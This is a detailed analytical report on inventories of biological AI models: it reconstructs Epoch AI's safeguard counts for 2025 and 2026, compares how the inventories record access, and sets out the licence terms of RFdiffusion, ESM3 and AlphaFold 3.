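In the audit of 50 models, 21 had no licence when the researchers first looked. They asked the developers to add one, mostly through public requests on the models' GitHub pages, and waited at least three weeks. Seven did, leaving 14 models (28%) without a licence. Ordinary copyright applies to code without a licence, so other people can read it but generally have no right to use or change it, apart from exceptions such as fair use. A third of the developers added a licence when asked, which suggests that many had forgotten it and weren't trying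 to restrict anything.

Epoch AI's earlier biology dataset was more precise on this point. Its *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes separate labels for weights that anyone may use without restriction, weights with restrictions on use, and weights for non-commercial use only. However, the researchers had filled in the access field for only 87 of the 368 models (24%) by June 2025. That percentage is not comparable to the 23% in the 2026 report, because it covers all models with any access information, including those that were not open.

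The 2026 database labels a model "Open weights" whether its weights are under the MIT licence or free only for academic research. The notes may include the licence terms in some cases, but users can't reliably sort or count models by them. To learn how many models are fully open, a user would have to find those with public weights, code and data, then look up each licence.

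## Epoch AI's counts of safeguards, 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's researchers also recorded safeguards for these models and found them in 3.2%, compared with just under 3% of models in their earlier biology dataset. The two counts cover different kinds of models and define a safeguard differently, and more than half of the models behind the 3.2% are frontier LLMs.

### The 2025 dataset

*Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) presented a dataset of more than 360 biological AI models. The dataset prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguard.

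Much of the work on this dataset went into estimating the computing power and data used to train models. On a page about those trends, Epoch AI says it searched the literature systematically only for models published since 2020 and added older ones only if they were already well established. Every model had to learn directly from biological data, which excludes most general-purpose chatbots. Epoch AI expected some important models to be missing. The result therefore describes a selection of prominent scientific models and can't be applied to all biological AI tools.

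Villalobos and Atanasov list data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals during use and access controls as examples of safeguards. The dataset's documentation defines about thirty fields but none for safeguards, and Epoch AI shares the safeguard entries only on request because it considers them sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, a web page that asked visitors for an institutional email address counted as having an access control.

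Villalobos and Atanasov say the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, and give as examples AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, a large protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. If they are right, a dataset that favours leading models will show a higher share with safeguards than one that also includes hundreds of obscure models.

### Where "3% of 375" comes from

People usually quote the 2025 result slightly differently, as only 3% of 375 biological AI tools having any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives these figures and cites the announcement by Villalobos and Atanasov, who wrote "over 360 models" and "fewer than 3%".

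The 375 tools are almost certainly the same dataset at a later date, after Epoch AI had added more models. The page on training trends counts 361 and the documentation counts 368 on 1 June 2025. Epoch AI published an updated file every day, so 375 would fit a later count. However, the public file leaves out the safeguard entries, so nobody could have recounted the safeguards from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* may use entries requested from Epoch AI, or it may combine the older percentage with the newer total. It makes little difference, since 3% of 375 is about 11 models.

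Epoch AI collected its information mostly from publications and did not survey developers. It found no safeguard for 97% of the 375 tools, but some of these could have safeguards that their developers have never written about, such as checks on users' identities. One online summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can therefore mislead when it repeats that only 3% of 375 "surveyed" tools have "any safeguards whatsoever".

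Readers could also easily mistake the 3% for a result from Epoch AI's new database, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in the same month as the database.

### The 2026 results

In the 2026 database, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all 1,196 models and for 35% of the 72 notable ones. Frontier LLMs account for most of this difference, since 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all other models. The 1.4% figure is therefore the relevant one for specialised biological tools.

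Epoch AI reports two related practices separately. A pre-release risk assessment is a formal process before the decision to release, such as a documented analysis of possible threats or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous. Epoch AI found risk assessments for 2.5% of models and evaluations for 2.3%, and 3% had at least one of the two. The 3% is separate from the 3.2% figure for safeguards.

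Frontier LLMs again made up the majority, at 60% of the models with risk assessments and 68% of those with evaluations. Epoch AI calls both practices standard for frontier LLMs and gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as examples. The few other models with such practices include Evo 2 and Google's AI Co-Scientist, a research agent.

Differences in what developers publish probably explain some of the gap between 95% and 1.4%, but hardly all of it. Companies release frontier LLMs with system cards, which describe safety testing in detail, while university groups usually publish journal articles about their methods and results. A group that discussed misuse with a biosecurity colleague might not mention it in the article.

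### How many models the percentages represent

Epoch AI's report gives percentages for safeguards but no counts. The counts in this part of the section are calculated from those percentages, which is possible because the counts are small.

Of the 1,196 models, 3.2% must be 38, because no other whole number rounds to that percentage. Likewise, 35% of the 72 notable models must be 25.

The report doesn't give the total number of frontier LLMs, but its percentages fit only a total of 22, of which 21 have safeguards. More than half of the 38 models with safeguards are frontier LLMs, so at least 20 frontier LLMs have them. Both 20 of 21 and 21 of 22 round to 95%. If the count were 20 of 21, the other 18 models with safeguards would make up 1.5% of the rest of the database. With 21 of 22, the remaining 17 make up 1.4% of the other 1,174 models, which matches the report.

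| Group | Models in group | With safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,196 | 38 | 3.2% |
| Notable models | 72 | 25 | 35% |
| Frontier LLMs | 22 | 21 | 95% |
| All other models | 1,174 | 17 | 1.4% |

By the same method, 30 models have risk assessments, 18 of them frontier LLMs, and 28 have evaluations, 19 of them frontier LLMs. That leaves 12 other models with a risk assessment and nine with an evaluation, each about 1% of the 1,174.

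Epoch AI reports the percentage of models with safeguards that have each type, which provides an independent check. Inference-time filtering means checking user inputs or model outputs while the model is in use.

| Type of safeguard | Frontier LLMs (of 21) | Other models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time filtering | 95% (20) | 6% (1) |
| Access restrictions | 62% (13) | Not reported |
| Post-training safety techniques | Not reported | 65% (11) |
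| Filtered training data | Not reported | 35% (6) |

All five percentages match whole numbers of models. If there were 16 or 18 other models with safeguards instead of 17, no whole number would give 35% or 65%, so these counts are very likely the ones Epoch AI used. Its figures are consistent with one another, but it may still have labelled some models incorrectly.

The groups are so small that the percentages look more precise than they are. Adding one more model with filtered training data would raise the 35% to 39%. The database counts model versions, so a team that released one filtered model in three sizes would account for three of the six. The 17 models may come from considerably fewer than 17 teams.

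In these counts, well-known biological models seem to have safeguards more often than obscure ones. All 22 frontier LLMs are probably among the 72 notable models, since they come from prominent developers. If so, four of the other 50 notable models (8%) have safeguards, compared with 13 of the 1,124 models outside the notable group (1.2%). This agrees with what Villalobos and Atanasov observed about the most capable models in 2025, though four models are little evidence.

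### What counted as a safeguard

Epoch AI used Gemini to look for safeguards in the papers for its 2026 database. The central rule was that the developers must have taken a concrete action. The instructions describe four types of action, with examples of what did and did not count.

| Type in the instructions | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Removing sequences from dangerous pathogens for safety reasons | Removing duplicates or poor-quality data |
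| Pre-release evaluation | Having biosecurity experts test the model for misuse potential | Measuring accuracy on a standard benchmark |
| Pre-release risk assessment | Analysing misuse scenarios with an established framework | Stating that the authors considered safety carefully |
| Post-training safety techniques | Screening users' inputs for harmful intent | Claiming safety measures without details |

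Many authors could write that they recognise the potential for misuse but believe the benefits of open release outweigh it. Gemini had to record that these authors had acknowledged a risk, but enter "None described" for safeguards. It had to do the same for authors who had only considered removing some data, or who planned to develop a safe version later.

This rule makes sense, because a sentence about benefits and risks does not change what anyone can do with the model. It also means that the 1.4% doesn't measure how many developers think about misuse. Gemini recorded acknowledgements of risk in a separate field, but Epoch AI's report doesn't give the total. The total would show whether most developers never consider misuse or consider it and decide that they need not act. Developers who have never considered it might respond to information, but those who have would need a reason to change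 their minds.

The researchers manually checked the safeguards that Gemini reported, which removed false positives but could not find safeguards that Gemini missed. Missed safeguards are mostly a concern for the 1,124 models outside the notable group, 13 of which were found to have safeguards. If Gemini missed half of the safeguards in that group, the true number there would be 26 and the share for the whole database would rise from 3.2% to 4.3%, so safeguards would still be rare.

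### Access restrictions and the count for biological tools

Epoch AI's report describes access restrictions, which limit who can use a model, as a safeguard, and 13 of the 21 frontier LLMs with safeguards have them. But the instructions to Gemini don't list access restrictions or inference-time filtering as types of safeguard. Both appear only in the results, so the researchers must have sorted the safeguards again later, probably when they checked the entries by hand.

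That order matters for biological tools. Suppose a university group releases a protein-design model only to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked, and takes no other measure against misuse. Under a literal reading of the instructions, Gemini should enter "None described". Unless the model is notable, no researcher would check the entry, and the model would count as having no safeguard. The same would happen to a model whose developers kept its weights private out of concern about misuse and explained this in their paper.

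The number of such tools is unknown, because the access labels don't include access on request either. The closest label is for models available only through an API, of which there are about 45. At most 22 of these are frontier LLMs, so at least 23 are other models. If all 23 restricted access to prevent misuse, and none was already counted among the 17, the share of other models with safeguards would rise from 1.4% to 3.4%. If all 45 were other models, the share would be 5.3%. These estimates are high, since many developers offer only an API for commercial reasons or for users' convenience.

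Up to six of the 17 other models with safeguards may have only an access restriction. Epoch AI doesn't report the exact number, but based on its counts by type, the other types of safeguard could cover all 17 models or as few as 11. Epoch AI does say that models outside the frontier LLMs "more commonly" use post-training techniques or data filtering than inference-time filtering.

It is somewhat surprising that 11 models have post-training safety techniques, because a sequence or structure model has little basis for refusing a request. One explanation is that some of the 11 are research agents, which receive requests in words. The "other models" group includes everything except frontier LLMs, so a system like AI Co-Scientist belongs to it. If several of the 11 are agents, the share of sequence and structure models with safeguards is even lower than 1.4%.

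### Open models with filtered training data

Open models can have safeguards. Epoch AI's two examples of filtered training data are Evo 2 and the open-weights version of ESM3. Both teams excluded certain viral sequences and other pathogen-related sequences. The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Anyone can download either model, although their licences differ.

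Filtering happens before training, so it suits a team that plans to publish its weights. This may be why Epoch AI mentions it for the open version of ESM3 in particular. But a model trained without data on human viruses will probably be less useful to researchers who study those viruses or develop vaccines against them.

Evo 2 therefore counts both as a model with open weights and as a model with a safeguard, and its team also reported a risk assessment and an evaluation. Most open models have no safeguard on record. Even if all 38 models with safeguards were among the roughly 275 with open weights, about 237 (86%) would have none. The real share is probably higher, because the 38 include many frontier LLMs whose developers sell access and keep the weights private. Researchers with a legitimate interest could calculate the exact share by requesting the safeguard entries from Epoch AI.

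Epoch AI counted thorough and token safeguards equally and did not assess how well they work, so the share of models with an effective documented safeguard is probably lower than 3.2%. It notes that some safeguards are easy to remove and that there may be technical limits to securing models with open weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that filtering training data is not enough on its own.

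Many of the 1,174 models without a documented safeguard may do nothing that would help someone with harmful aims, so their developers would have no reason to add one. It would be more useful to know what share of the models that could cause serious harm have safeguards. If there were 200 such models, including all 17 with safeguards, the share would be 8.5%, about six times the 1.4% for all models. More than nine in ten would still have no documented safeguard. Breaking the safeguard figures down by category would be a first step towards this number, but Epoch AI's report doesn't do that.

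### Why 3% and 3.2% are not a trend

The two results appear to show no change between 2025 and 2026, but this depends on which part of the 2026 database is compared with the 2025 dataset.

| Part of the 2026 database | Share with safeguards | Apparent change from "fewer than 3%" |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% | Almost none |
| All models except frontier LLMs | 1.4% | A fall |
| Notable models except frontier LLMs | About 8% | A rise |

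The whole database is a poor match for the 2025 dataset, which was limited to models trained directly on biological data, because it includes the 22 frontier LLMs. Even without them, the two differ because the 2025 dataset focused on leading models, while the 2026 search also picked up hundreds of little-known ones, which rarely have safeguards. The notable models are closer in prominence to the 2025 selection, but the 8% represents only four models and rests on the assumption that all the frontier LLMs are notable.

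The two counts also define safeguards differently. Villalobos and Atanasov counted risk evaluations as safeguards in 2025, but Epoch AI reported them separately in 2026. Adding the 12 risk assessments and nine evaluations among models other than frontier LLMs could raise the number of models with some safeguard from 17 (1.4%) to as many as 38 (3.2%), if no model appeared in more than one of these groups. The 2025 definition also included access controls, but Gemini did not look for them as a type of safeguard in 2026.

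The two counts also cover different periods. The 2025 dataset includes models from before 2020, when few people in the field were discussing the misuse of AI, while the 2026 database starts around September 2024. If developers had become more careful in recent years, the share of models with safeguards should be higher in 2026. But the 2026 database also includes many more obscure models, which would lower the share, and the two effects can't be separated using the totals alone.

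Researchers could measure a trend by applying one definition to models from different years. The 2026 database records release dates, so someone with access to the safeguard entries could calculate the share of models with safeguards for each quarter. But with only 17 models over about 17 months, one or two releases could reverse the apparent trend. It would be better to add access restrictions to the list of safeguards, then give Gemini the 2026 instructions and the papers behind the 2025 dataset. There are only a few hundred papers, and a person would need to check just the entries with reported safeguards and a sample of the others.

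## Licences and access terms of individual tools

A tool can have open weights but still bar some users, for example through a licence that allows only universities and other non-commercial organisations to use it. Epoch AI's 2026 database has no column for licences, so it doesn't cover such restrictions. To find out what people may do with a particular tool, one has to read the developer's terms, which may differ for the code and the weights and may change after release.

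### Which inventories record licences

Epoch AI's earlier biology dataset is part of a larger database of 3,731 AI models of all kinds, including chatbots and image generators. Both use the same six access labels to distinguish between terms of use, and Epoch AI lists these labels in its documentation.

| Label | What the public can do |
|---|---|
| Open weights (unrestricted) | Download the weights and use them freely |
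| Open weights (restricted use) | Download the weights, but use them only within certain limits |
| Open weights (non-commercial) | Download the weights, but not use them commercially |
| API access | Use the model through a programming interface, and sometimes a hosted service as well |
| Hosted access (no API) | Use the model only through a hosted service |
| Unreleased | Nothing |

These labels show whether a drug company may use a model. Epoch AI doesn't say exactly where unrestricted use ends, but it gives Meta's language model Llama 2 70B as an example of restricted use. A biological tool whose licence allowed business use but prohibited certain purposes would presumably get the same label.

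Epoch AI filled in the access field for only 24% of the models in its biology dataset, compared with 77% in its general database. It filled in the training code field for 17% of the biology models and 65% of the general ones. The biology dataset is a public download, so anyone can count how many of the labelled models allow commercial use. That share might not hold for the unlabelled models, because the researchers may have looked up the terms of well-known models first.

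None of the six labels fits a model whose developer sends the weights only to approved applicants. The three open-weights labels apply only if the public can download the weights, and "unreleased" applies only if the public has no access.

The Global Risk Index is also of little help on licences, because tools it counts as fully open source may still have restrictive ones. Some inventories of general-purpose AI are more useful for this. The European Open Source AI Index, updated in August 2026, covers models for text, images, code, video and audio, and lists the licence separately from the availability of the weights, training data and training code. A biological inventory could do the same, but someone would have to read each tool's licence, and some tools have two or more.

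### The Biosecurity Statements Repository

Shiying He and PT Nhean's *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (2025) is much smaller but records access in more detail. It contains between 10 and 20 examples of what developers of biological design tools and other AI models have written about biosecurity and what they have done about it. It is meant for developers who know their tool could be misused and want to see how others have handled this. The first draft, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, has entries last updated in July.

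The survey is based on a search for public statements, journal articles and practices, and the tools were sorted by hand. One tab of the spreadsheet lists the tools and their categories, and another quotes the developers' exact wording. Four of the categories deal with access and safety.

| Category | Possible values |
|---|---|
| How users interact with the model | Local execution, API access, secure server, not reported |
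| Paywall | None; paid with free trials; paid without free trials; paid with a free version; not reported |
| Access management | Authentication, open weights, open source |
| Biosecurity actions | Eight values, including expert engagement, curated training data and evaluations for dual-use risk |

The repository has values for authentication, where the developer verifies the user's identity before granting access, and for a secure server, which has strong access restrictions and lets the developer, for example, monitor use. Epoch AI's 2026 database has no equivalent of either, so it would label both an open web page and one that requires a login "web interface". The difference matters for managing risk. Carter and Butchello argue that developers can broaden access to a tool by offering it through a programming interface, provided there is appropriate oversight. Readers can't tell whether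 a developer has followed this advice from an inventory that doesn't record the oversight.

The repository has no category for licence or commercial use, and its paywall category is not a substitute, because a tool can be free of charge but closed to companies. Its "API access" category includes any web-based platform, so it combines web pages and programming interfaces, which Epoch AI separates. The repository lists Google's AI Co-Scientist as "Not reported" because Google had released it only to a small group of scientists for testing. This label makes a known restriction on access look like missing information.

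He and Nhean summarise the entry for AlphaFold 3 as free access through a secure server after authentication. This accurately describes Google's web page, but by July 2025 approved researchers could also run AlphaFold 3 on their own machines. The repository could have recorded both routes, because it has a "local execution" value and allows several values per tool.

The share of tools in this small collection that require authentication is not a meaningful estimate for biological tools in general, because He and Nhean looked for developers who had said or done something about biosecurity, and few have. Suppose there were 1,000 tools, and the developers of 30 had published a biosecurity statement. If 20 of those 30 tools required authentication, along with 10 of the other 970, the true share would be 3%, but a collection of only the 30 would give 67%. Adding more tools found in the same way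 would not correct the error. The repository is useful for showing what kinds of access terms and safety statements exist.

### The terms of three protein tools

A label such as "open" can leave out much of what a tool's licence and terms specify, as RFdiffusion, AlphaFold 3 and the open version of ESM3 illustrate. RFdiffusion is the predecessor of RFdiffusion3, and AlphaFold 3 can predict the structures of proteins, both alone and in combination with other molecules such as candidate drugs. The three are well-known examples rather than a sample, so they cannot be used to judge how common such terms are.

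| | RFdiffusion | ESM3 (open version) | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Institute for Protein Design, University of Washington | EvolutionaryScale | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs |
| Code licence | BSD | EvolutionaryScale's own agreement | Apache 2.0, previously a non-commercial Creative Commons licence |
| Terms for the weights | Free for non-profit and for-profit use | The same agreement as the code | Separate terms of use |
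| Commercial use of the weights | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Application for the weights | No | No, but users must accept the agreement | Yes |
| Date of the terms | March 2023 | December 2025 | June 2026 |

The table has no row for training data, because licences for code and weights usually don't settle whether the data are public. The ESM3 agreement, for example, defines the model as its code and weights. AlphaFold 3's documentation lists the public databases that the program searches when it makes a prediction, including the Protein Data Bank and UniProt, with the licence of each. This list doesn't show that the training data are public.

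#### RFdiffusion

RFdiffusion has the most permissive terms of the three. In Baker Lab's *RFdiffusion now free and open source* (2023), its developers announced that companies as well as non-profit organisations could use it for free. The licence, reproduced in University of Washington's *RFdiffusion / LICENSE* (2023), is a BSD licence, which lets anyone change the software and pass it on as long as they keep the copyright notice. A Hugging Face user uploaded that copy of the file along with hundreds of others. The licence allows such copies, so users don't depend on the university to keep the software online.

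The terms can also depend on where someone gets the tool. RFdiffusion's developers offered it as a download and through ColabFold, an online platform that runs on Google's cloud service. NVIDIA now hosts it too and states that it is available for commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026). Anyone who tries it there must accept NVIDIA's trial service terms and model licence in addition to the BSD licence. Someone compiling an inventory with one entry per model would have to choose which terms to record.

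A later version of the tool, RFdiffusion3, was released with more of its components. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) reports that both the training code and the weights are on GitHub, so other laboratories can retrain the model with their own data as well as run it.

#### ESM3

Anyone can download the code and weights of the open version of ESM3, but EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* allows only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes and government bodies, to use them.

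RFdiffusion and ESM3 would both qualify as "open weights" in Epoch AI's 2026 database. A university laboratory might not notice the difference in their commercial terms until it started a company or accepted a contract from one. The label describes fairly well who can obtain a model, but it can overstate how open the model is to industry.

#### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 has the most complicated terms, partly because Google DeepMind released it in stages. In May 2024 it offered limited access through a web page and withheld the code, which researchers criticised. It released the code that November. Press coverage described this as open-sourcing, but VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3 ushering in a new era* also reported that users needed Google's permission to get the weights. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that only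 non-commercial organisations could use them.

AlphaFold 3's current code licence allows companies to use and adapt the code, but the code can't make predictions without the model's weights. Google DeepMind's request form for the weights requires applicants to name a non-commercial organisation they belong to. A biologist whose only affiliation is a small drug company therefore couldn't complete the form to get the weights and predict how a candidate drug binds to a protein. She couldn't use the public web page for this work either, because it is only for non-commercial use. The web page also supports fewer ligands (molecules that bind to a protein) than the downloadable version.

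She might then ask a friend at a university to run the prediction, but the terms forbid research on behalf of commercial organisations. She cannot use predictions that university researchers have already published either, because the ban on commercial use covers the model's output as well as its weights. Researchers who share predictions must state that Google's output terms still apply, and nobody may use the output to train a similar structure-prediction model. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026) mentions versions that independent groups have since developed. One of these is probably her best option, but she would have to check the licence of each.

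University researchers can get access to *AlphaFold 3* fairly easily. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply within a few hours to a few days. The terms can still cause difficulties for shared computing facilities. Monash University installs the program on its computing cluster but leaves out the weights, so that each user applies to Google and learns about the legal limits. Its *AlphaFold 3* guide recommends legal advice for projects that have, or may have, commercial interests. Researchers there need the university's approval to use the software and Google's approval to use the weights, so they cannot get access anonymously.

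### Licences that change after release

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in 2024 under a Creative Commons licence that ruled out commercial use. By June 2026, the *AlphaFold 3* README file listed the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The company's request form still listed the old licence in April 2026. The README file is the better guide to the current terms because it comes with the code, so a survey that relied on the form would record a restriction on the code that no longer applied.

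The change to AlphaFold 3's code licence did not affect the model's weights, which remain closed to companies. A company may now use the code commercially, but the repository contains only the code for running the model, so the company would need to write its own training code and produce its own weights before it could predict anything. A survey that judged openness by the code licence alone would overstate how much more open AlphaFold 3 has become.

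Changes like this are a particular problem for surveys based on papers. The AlphaFold 3 paper came out in 2024, before the code was public, and the licence changed again later. A survey that relied on the paper would miss both the code release and the new licence. Recording when the terms were last checked wouldn't prevent this, but it would show readers which entries were likely to be out of date.

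Google also sets separate terms for the code and weights of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. According to the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, the source code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the weights are under Google's own terms. Under those terms, derivatives include any other model created by transferring patterns from AlphaGenome's weights or output so that it performs similarly, even if no AlphaGenome files are copied. A table with one licence entry per tool would list AlphaGenome as "Apache 2.0" and leave out the terms for its weights.

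### Is an application form a safeguard?

AlphaFold 3's weights are available on request, but it is unclear whether the request form guards against misuse. Applicants give their name, country, organisation and organisational email address, with a link that confirms the organisation exists. According to Boston University's description, the only question on the form's second page is whether they intend to give colleagues access to the weights. They don't have to describe their research. Google DeepMind decides at its sole discretion, so it may make checks that aren't shown on the form.

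The published conditions mostly protect commercial interests. They exclude companies and forbid users from training competing models. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, develops drugs with this technology, which gives Google a business reason for such conditions. To prevent misuse of the highest-risk tools, Carter and Butchello instead propose that applicants provide documents about a specific project, whether or not they work for a company.

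The request form could still help to prevent misuse. Users may share the weights only within their organisation. Each copy contains an identifier unique to the application, so if a copy appeared elsewhere, Google could trace it to the person who requested it. Google may also keep records of who downloaded the weights to investigate violations of the terms. Google DeepMind says that it consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, about the risks of the AlphaFold models. Villalobos and Atanasov recorded safeguards for AlphaFold 3, but whether these included the request form is not public.

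### How the inventories would label the three tools

Applying the published definitions to these three tools shows roughly what each inventory can distinguish. The table covers only how people obtain or use the models. He and Nhean assigned the repository's labels for AlphaFold 3, and the other labels follow from the definitions.

| Tool | Epoch AI's general database | Epoch AI's 2026 database | Biosecurity Statements Repository |
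|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion (download) | Open weights (unrestricted) | Open weights | Local execution, open weights |
| ESM3 (open version) | Open weights (non-commercial) | Open weights | Local execution, open weights |
| AlphaFold 3 | Hosted access (no API) | Web interface | Secure server, authentication |

Only the general database distinguishes RFdiffusion from ESM3, using labels that Epoch AI replaced with simpler ones in 2026. Restoring those labels would let users count the open-weight models that allow commercial use. The labels in both of Epoch AI's databases describe AlphaFold 3's web page but not the weights that Google sends to approved applicants. The repository could cover these weights by combining its values "local execution" and "authentication". It would then be the only one of the three to record that a university can run AlphaFold 3 on its own machines but must first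 identify itself to Google.

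## University and company releases compared

RFdiffusion, developed by a university, allows commercial use of its weights, while AlphaFold 3 and the open version of ESM3, developed by companies, do not. Three tools are too few to establish the common view that academic groups release their biological AI tools openly and companies restrict theirs, though these three fit it. The large inventories don't settle the question either, because they count developers and access separately.

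### Who builds the tools

Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, followed by research institutes and then companies. Epoch AI contrasts this with frontier LLMs, which come mostly from well-funded companies. The United States and China together produced most of the biological models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland each produced far fewer, and other countries only a handful each.

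Epoch AI has organisation and country data for only 865 of the 1,196 models (72%), because it links models to organisations through their papers. This method sometimes misses contributing institutions, so Epoch AI describes the figures as broad patterns, not precise counts.

Universities would probably still lead if the gaps in the data were filled. If they built at least 599 of the 865 models (69%), they built more than half of the whole database even if they built none of the other 331. International collaboration is harder to estimate. Of the 865 models, 249 (29%) involved organisations from more than one country, but the share for the whole database could be anywhere from 21% to 48%. Epoch AI also records only the country of an organisation's headquarters, so it misses collaborations between a company's laboratories in different countries.

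Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models than in the full database. Epoch AI calls this a reversal and concludes that the most impactful and visible models tend to come from industry. That may be true, but Epoch AI's method of choosing notable models favours companies in two ways.

The 72 notable models probably include all 22 frontier LLMs, which come from companies and were not made for biology. If so, these LLMs alone make up 31% of the list. If companies had built 40 of the 72 models, to take an invented number, they would have built only 18 of the 50 that are not frontier LLMs, or 36%. Universities and institutes would then lead among the models that most biologists would call biological tools.

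A model could also qualify as notable on its developer's reputation alone, before anyone had cited it. Epoch AI's instructions to Gemini listed developers to look for, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the biotechnology companies Profluent and Chai Discovery, and universities such as Harvard and Stanford. The database records which criteria each notable model met, so a reader could repeat the comparison using only the models that qualified through citations or GitHub stars.

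### The missing comparison

None of the main inventories breaks down release modes by type of developer. Epoch AI's report gives its access figures for all 1,196 models together. The framework of the Global Risk Index, as Zakaria presented it, covers each tool's release date, location and availability, but not whether a university or a company built it. RAND expects its planned Observatory to identify "sectors" that need closer scrutiny, so figures by developer type may follow.

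No smaller study seems to have made the comparison either. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* records access in detail, but its few examples are too selective to give meaningful percentages by developer type. Eaves and colleagues' audit of 50 protein–ligand models is a better starting point because they checked the released files directly. Someone would still have to sort the models by developer, and the result would cover one small field.

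Epoch AI's totals do limit what the answer could be. The 23% of models with open weights is a weighted average of the share among university models and the share among all others:

0.23 = *u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*

Here *u* is the universities' share of the database, *a* is the share of university models with open weights, and *b* is the share of all other models with open weights. Since *b* must lie between 0 and 1, each value of *u* limits the range of *a*. Epoch AI calls *u* a vast majority but gives no percentage in its text, so the values in the first column are examples.

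| Universities' share of the database | Possible open-weights share, university models | Possible open-weights share, other models |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0–38% | 0–58% |
| 70% | 0–33% | 0–77% |
| 80% | 4–29% | 0–100% |
| 90% | 14–26% | 0–100% |

If universities built 80% of the models, the papers for at most 29% of university models announce downloadable weights. By that measure, most academic tools are not open, though the true share with open weights is probably higher, as it is for the whole database. Under the same assumption, between about half and three-quarters of university models have open inference code. The totals provide almost no information about companies, whose models are too few to affect the average much.

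Anyone could replace these ranges with actual figures by using Epoch AI's public download. It has a table of models with their access labels and a table of papers with their authors' organisations. Each model's entry links to its paper, so a researcher could join the two tables, but would have to classify each organisation as a university, research institute or company because neither table records the type.

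Epoch AI's general database already sorts developers into categories such as industry, and a researcher could copy the category for every organisation that also appears in the newer biology database. The older biology dataset is part of the general database, so it needs no joining. DataHub, a site that republishes public datasets, lists the developer's category and the availability of training code in the same table. A first comparison could therefore take minutes, but few models in the older dataset have an access label. If 30 of the 87 labelled models came from companies and about half of all 87 were open, a difference of less than about 22 percentage points between the open shares of company and other models could easily be due to chance.

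The 2026 database would allow a more precise comparison. If 86 of the 865 models with organisation data came from companies, a test could detect a gap of about nine percentage points in the share of models with open weights. Counting each paper once would be a sensible check, because the database lists each version of a model separately.

Organisations that don't fit one type are harder to classify. RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN are usually called academic tools, and a university institute led their development. But they also belong to the Rosetta Commons, a consortium of developers from more than 100 academic and private-sector laboratories, according to Rosetta Commons (2025) in its response to a US government request for information. A paper with authors from a university and a drug company could count as academic, industrial or both. Putting such papers in a third group would at least show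 how much the result depends on them.

A company can also become part of a non-profit. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of recent developments for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, has acquired EvolutionaryScale, which was a company when it released ESM3. Comparisons of how developers behave should therefore use their status at the time of release.

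### Drug companies and chatbot companies

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who led RAND's study *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, gave the best-known recent statement of the common view. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), she thinks access to many of the tools and data that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies generate is already restricted because they are proprietary. She is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes.

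Guerra gave no figures, and her claim covers all of industry, including tools that companies never describe in public. She may know a good deal about such tools from conversations with companies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she previously led strategic partnerships at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. Her statement is expert testimony about tools that the inventories mostly leave out, so a count of published papers can neither confirm nor refute it.

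Teran reports in her review that Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, which both use AI to design drugs, give outsiders no access to their latest models. Isomorphic Labs attributes the improved performance of its newest system, IsoDDE, partly to data that it hasn't made public. Teran expects private data to widen the gap between open and proprietary tools. The OpenFold consortium, which builds open alternatives to AlphaFold, has released all its training data, but she considers it an exception.

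The safeguard counts in Epoch AI's 2026 database don't show whether biotechnology companies use safeguards more often than universities do. Of the 38 models with safeguards, 21 are frontier LLMs, which companies build, but what makers of general chatbots do is poor evidence about biotechnology companies. Epoch AI doesn't break down the other 17 by developer. Its two examples of filtered training data are Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, and the open version of ESM3, whose developer was then a company.

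A chatbot company earns money from public access to its model, so it has to offer the model widely. Because it controls use through its servers, it can hold back particular biological abilities while selling everything else. Anthropic, for example, announced that Claude had designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 14 targets, but Axios reports that the company doesn't offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. OpenAI restricted access to a whole model, GPT-Rosalind, which it built for the life sciences and released in April 2026 only to approved organisations, such as the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

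A drug company can earn money from a model without letting outsiders use it, by selling the medicines or licensing the molecules that the model helped to find. It may never announce that the model exists. Other biotechnology companies sell access, and one of Teran's interviewees described a growing number that offer protein design through web pages or programming interfaces. Customers can use the tool this way while the company keeps the weights and data private.

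A survey that groups all these firms as "industry" would give a misleading percentage of models with open weights. For example, if companies hypothetically had 60 biological tools in the database and 20 had open weights, the share would be 33%. Adding the 22 frontier LLMs, whose weights are private, would lower it to 24%. Epoch AI's database has a column that marks frontier LLMs, so they are easy to remove.

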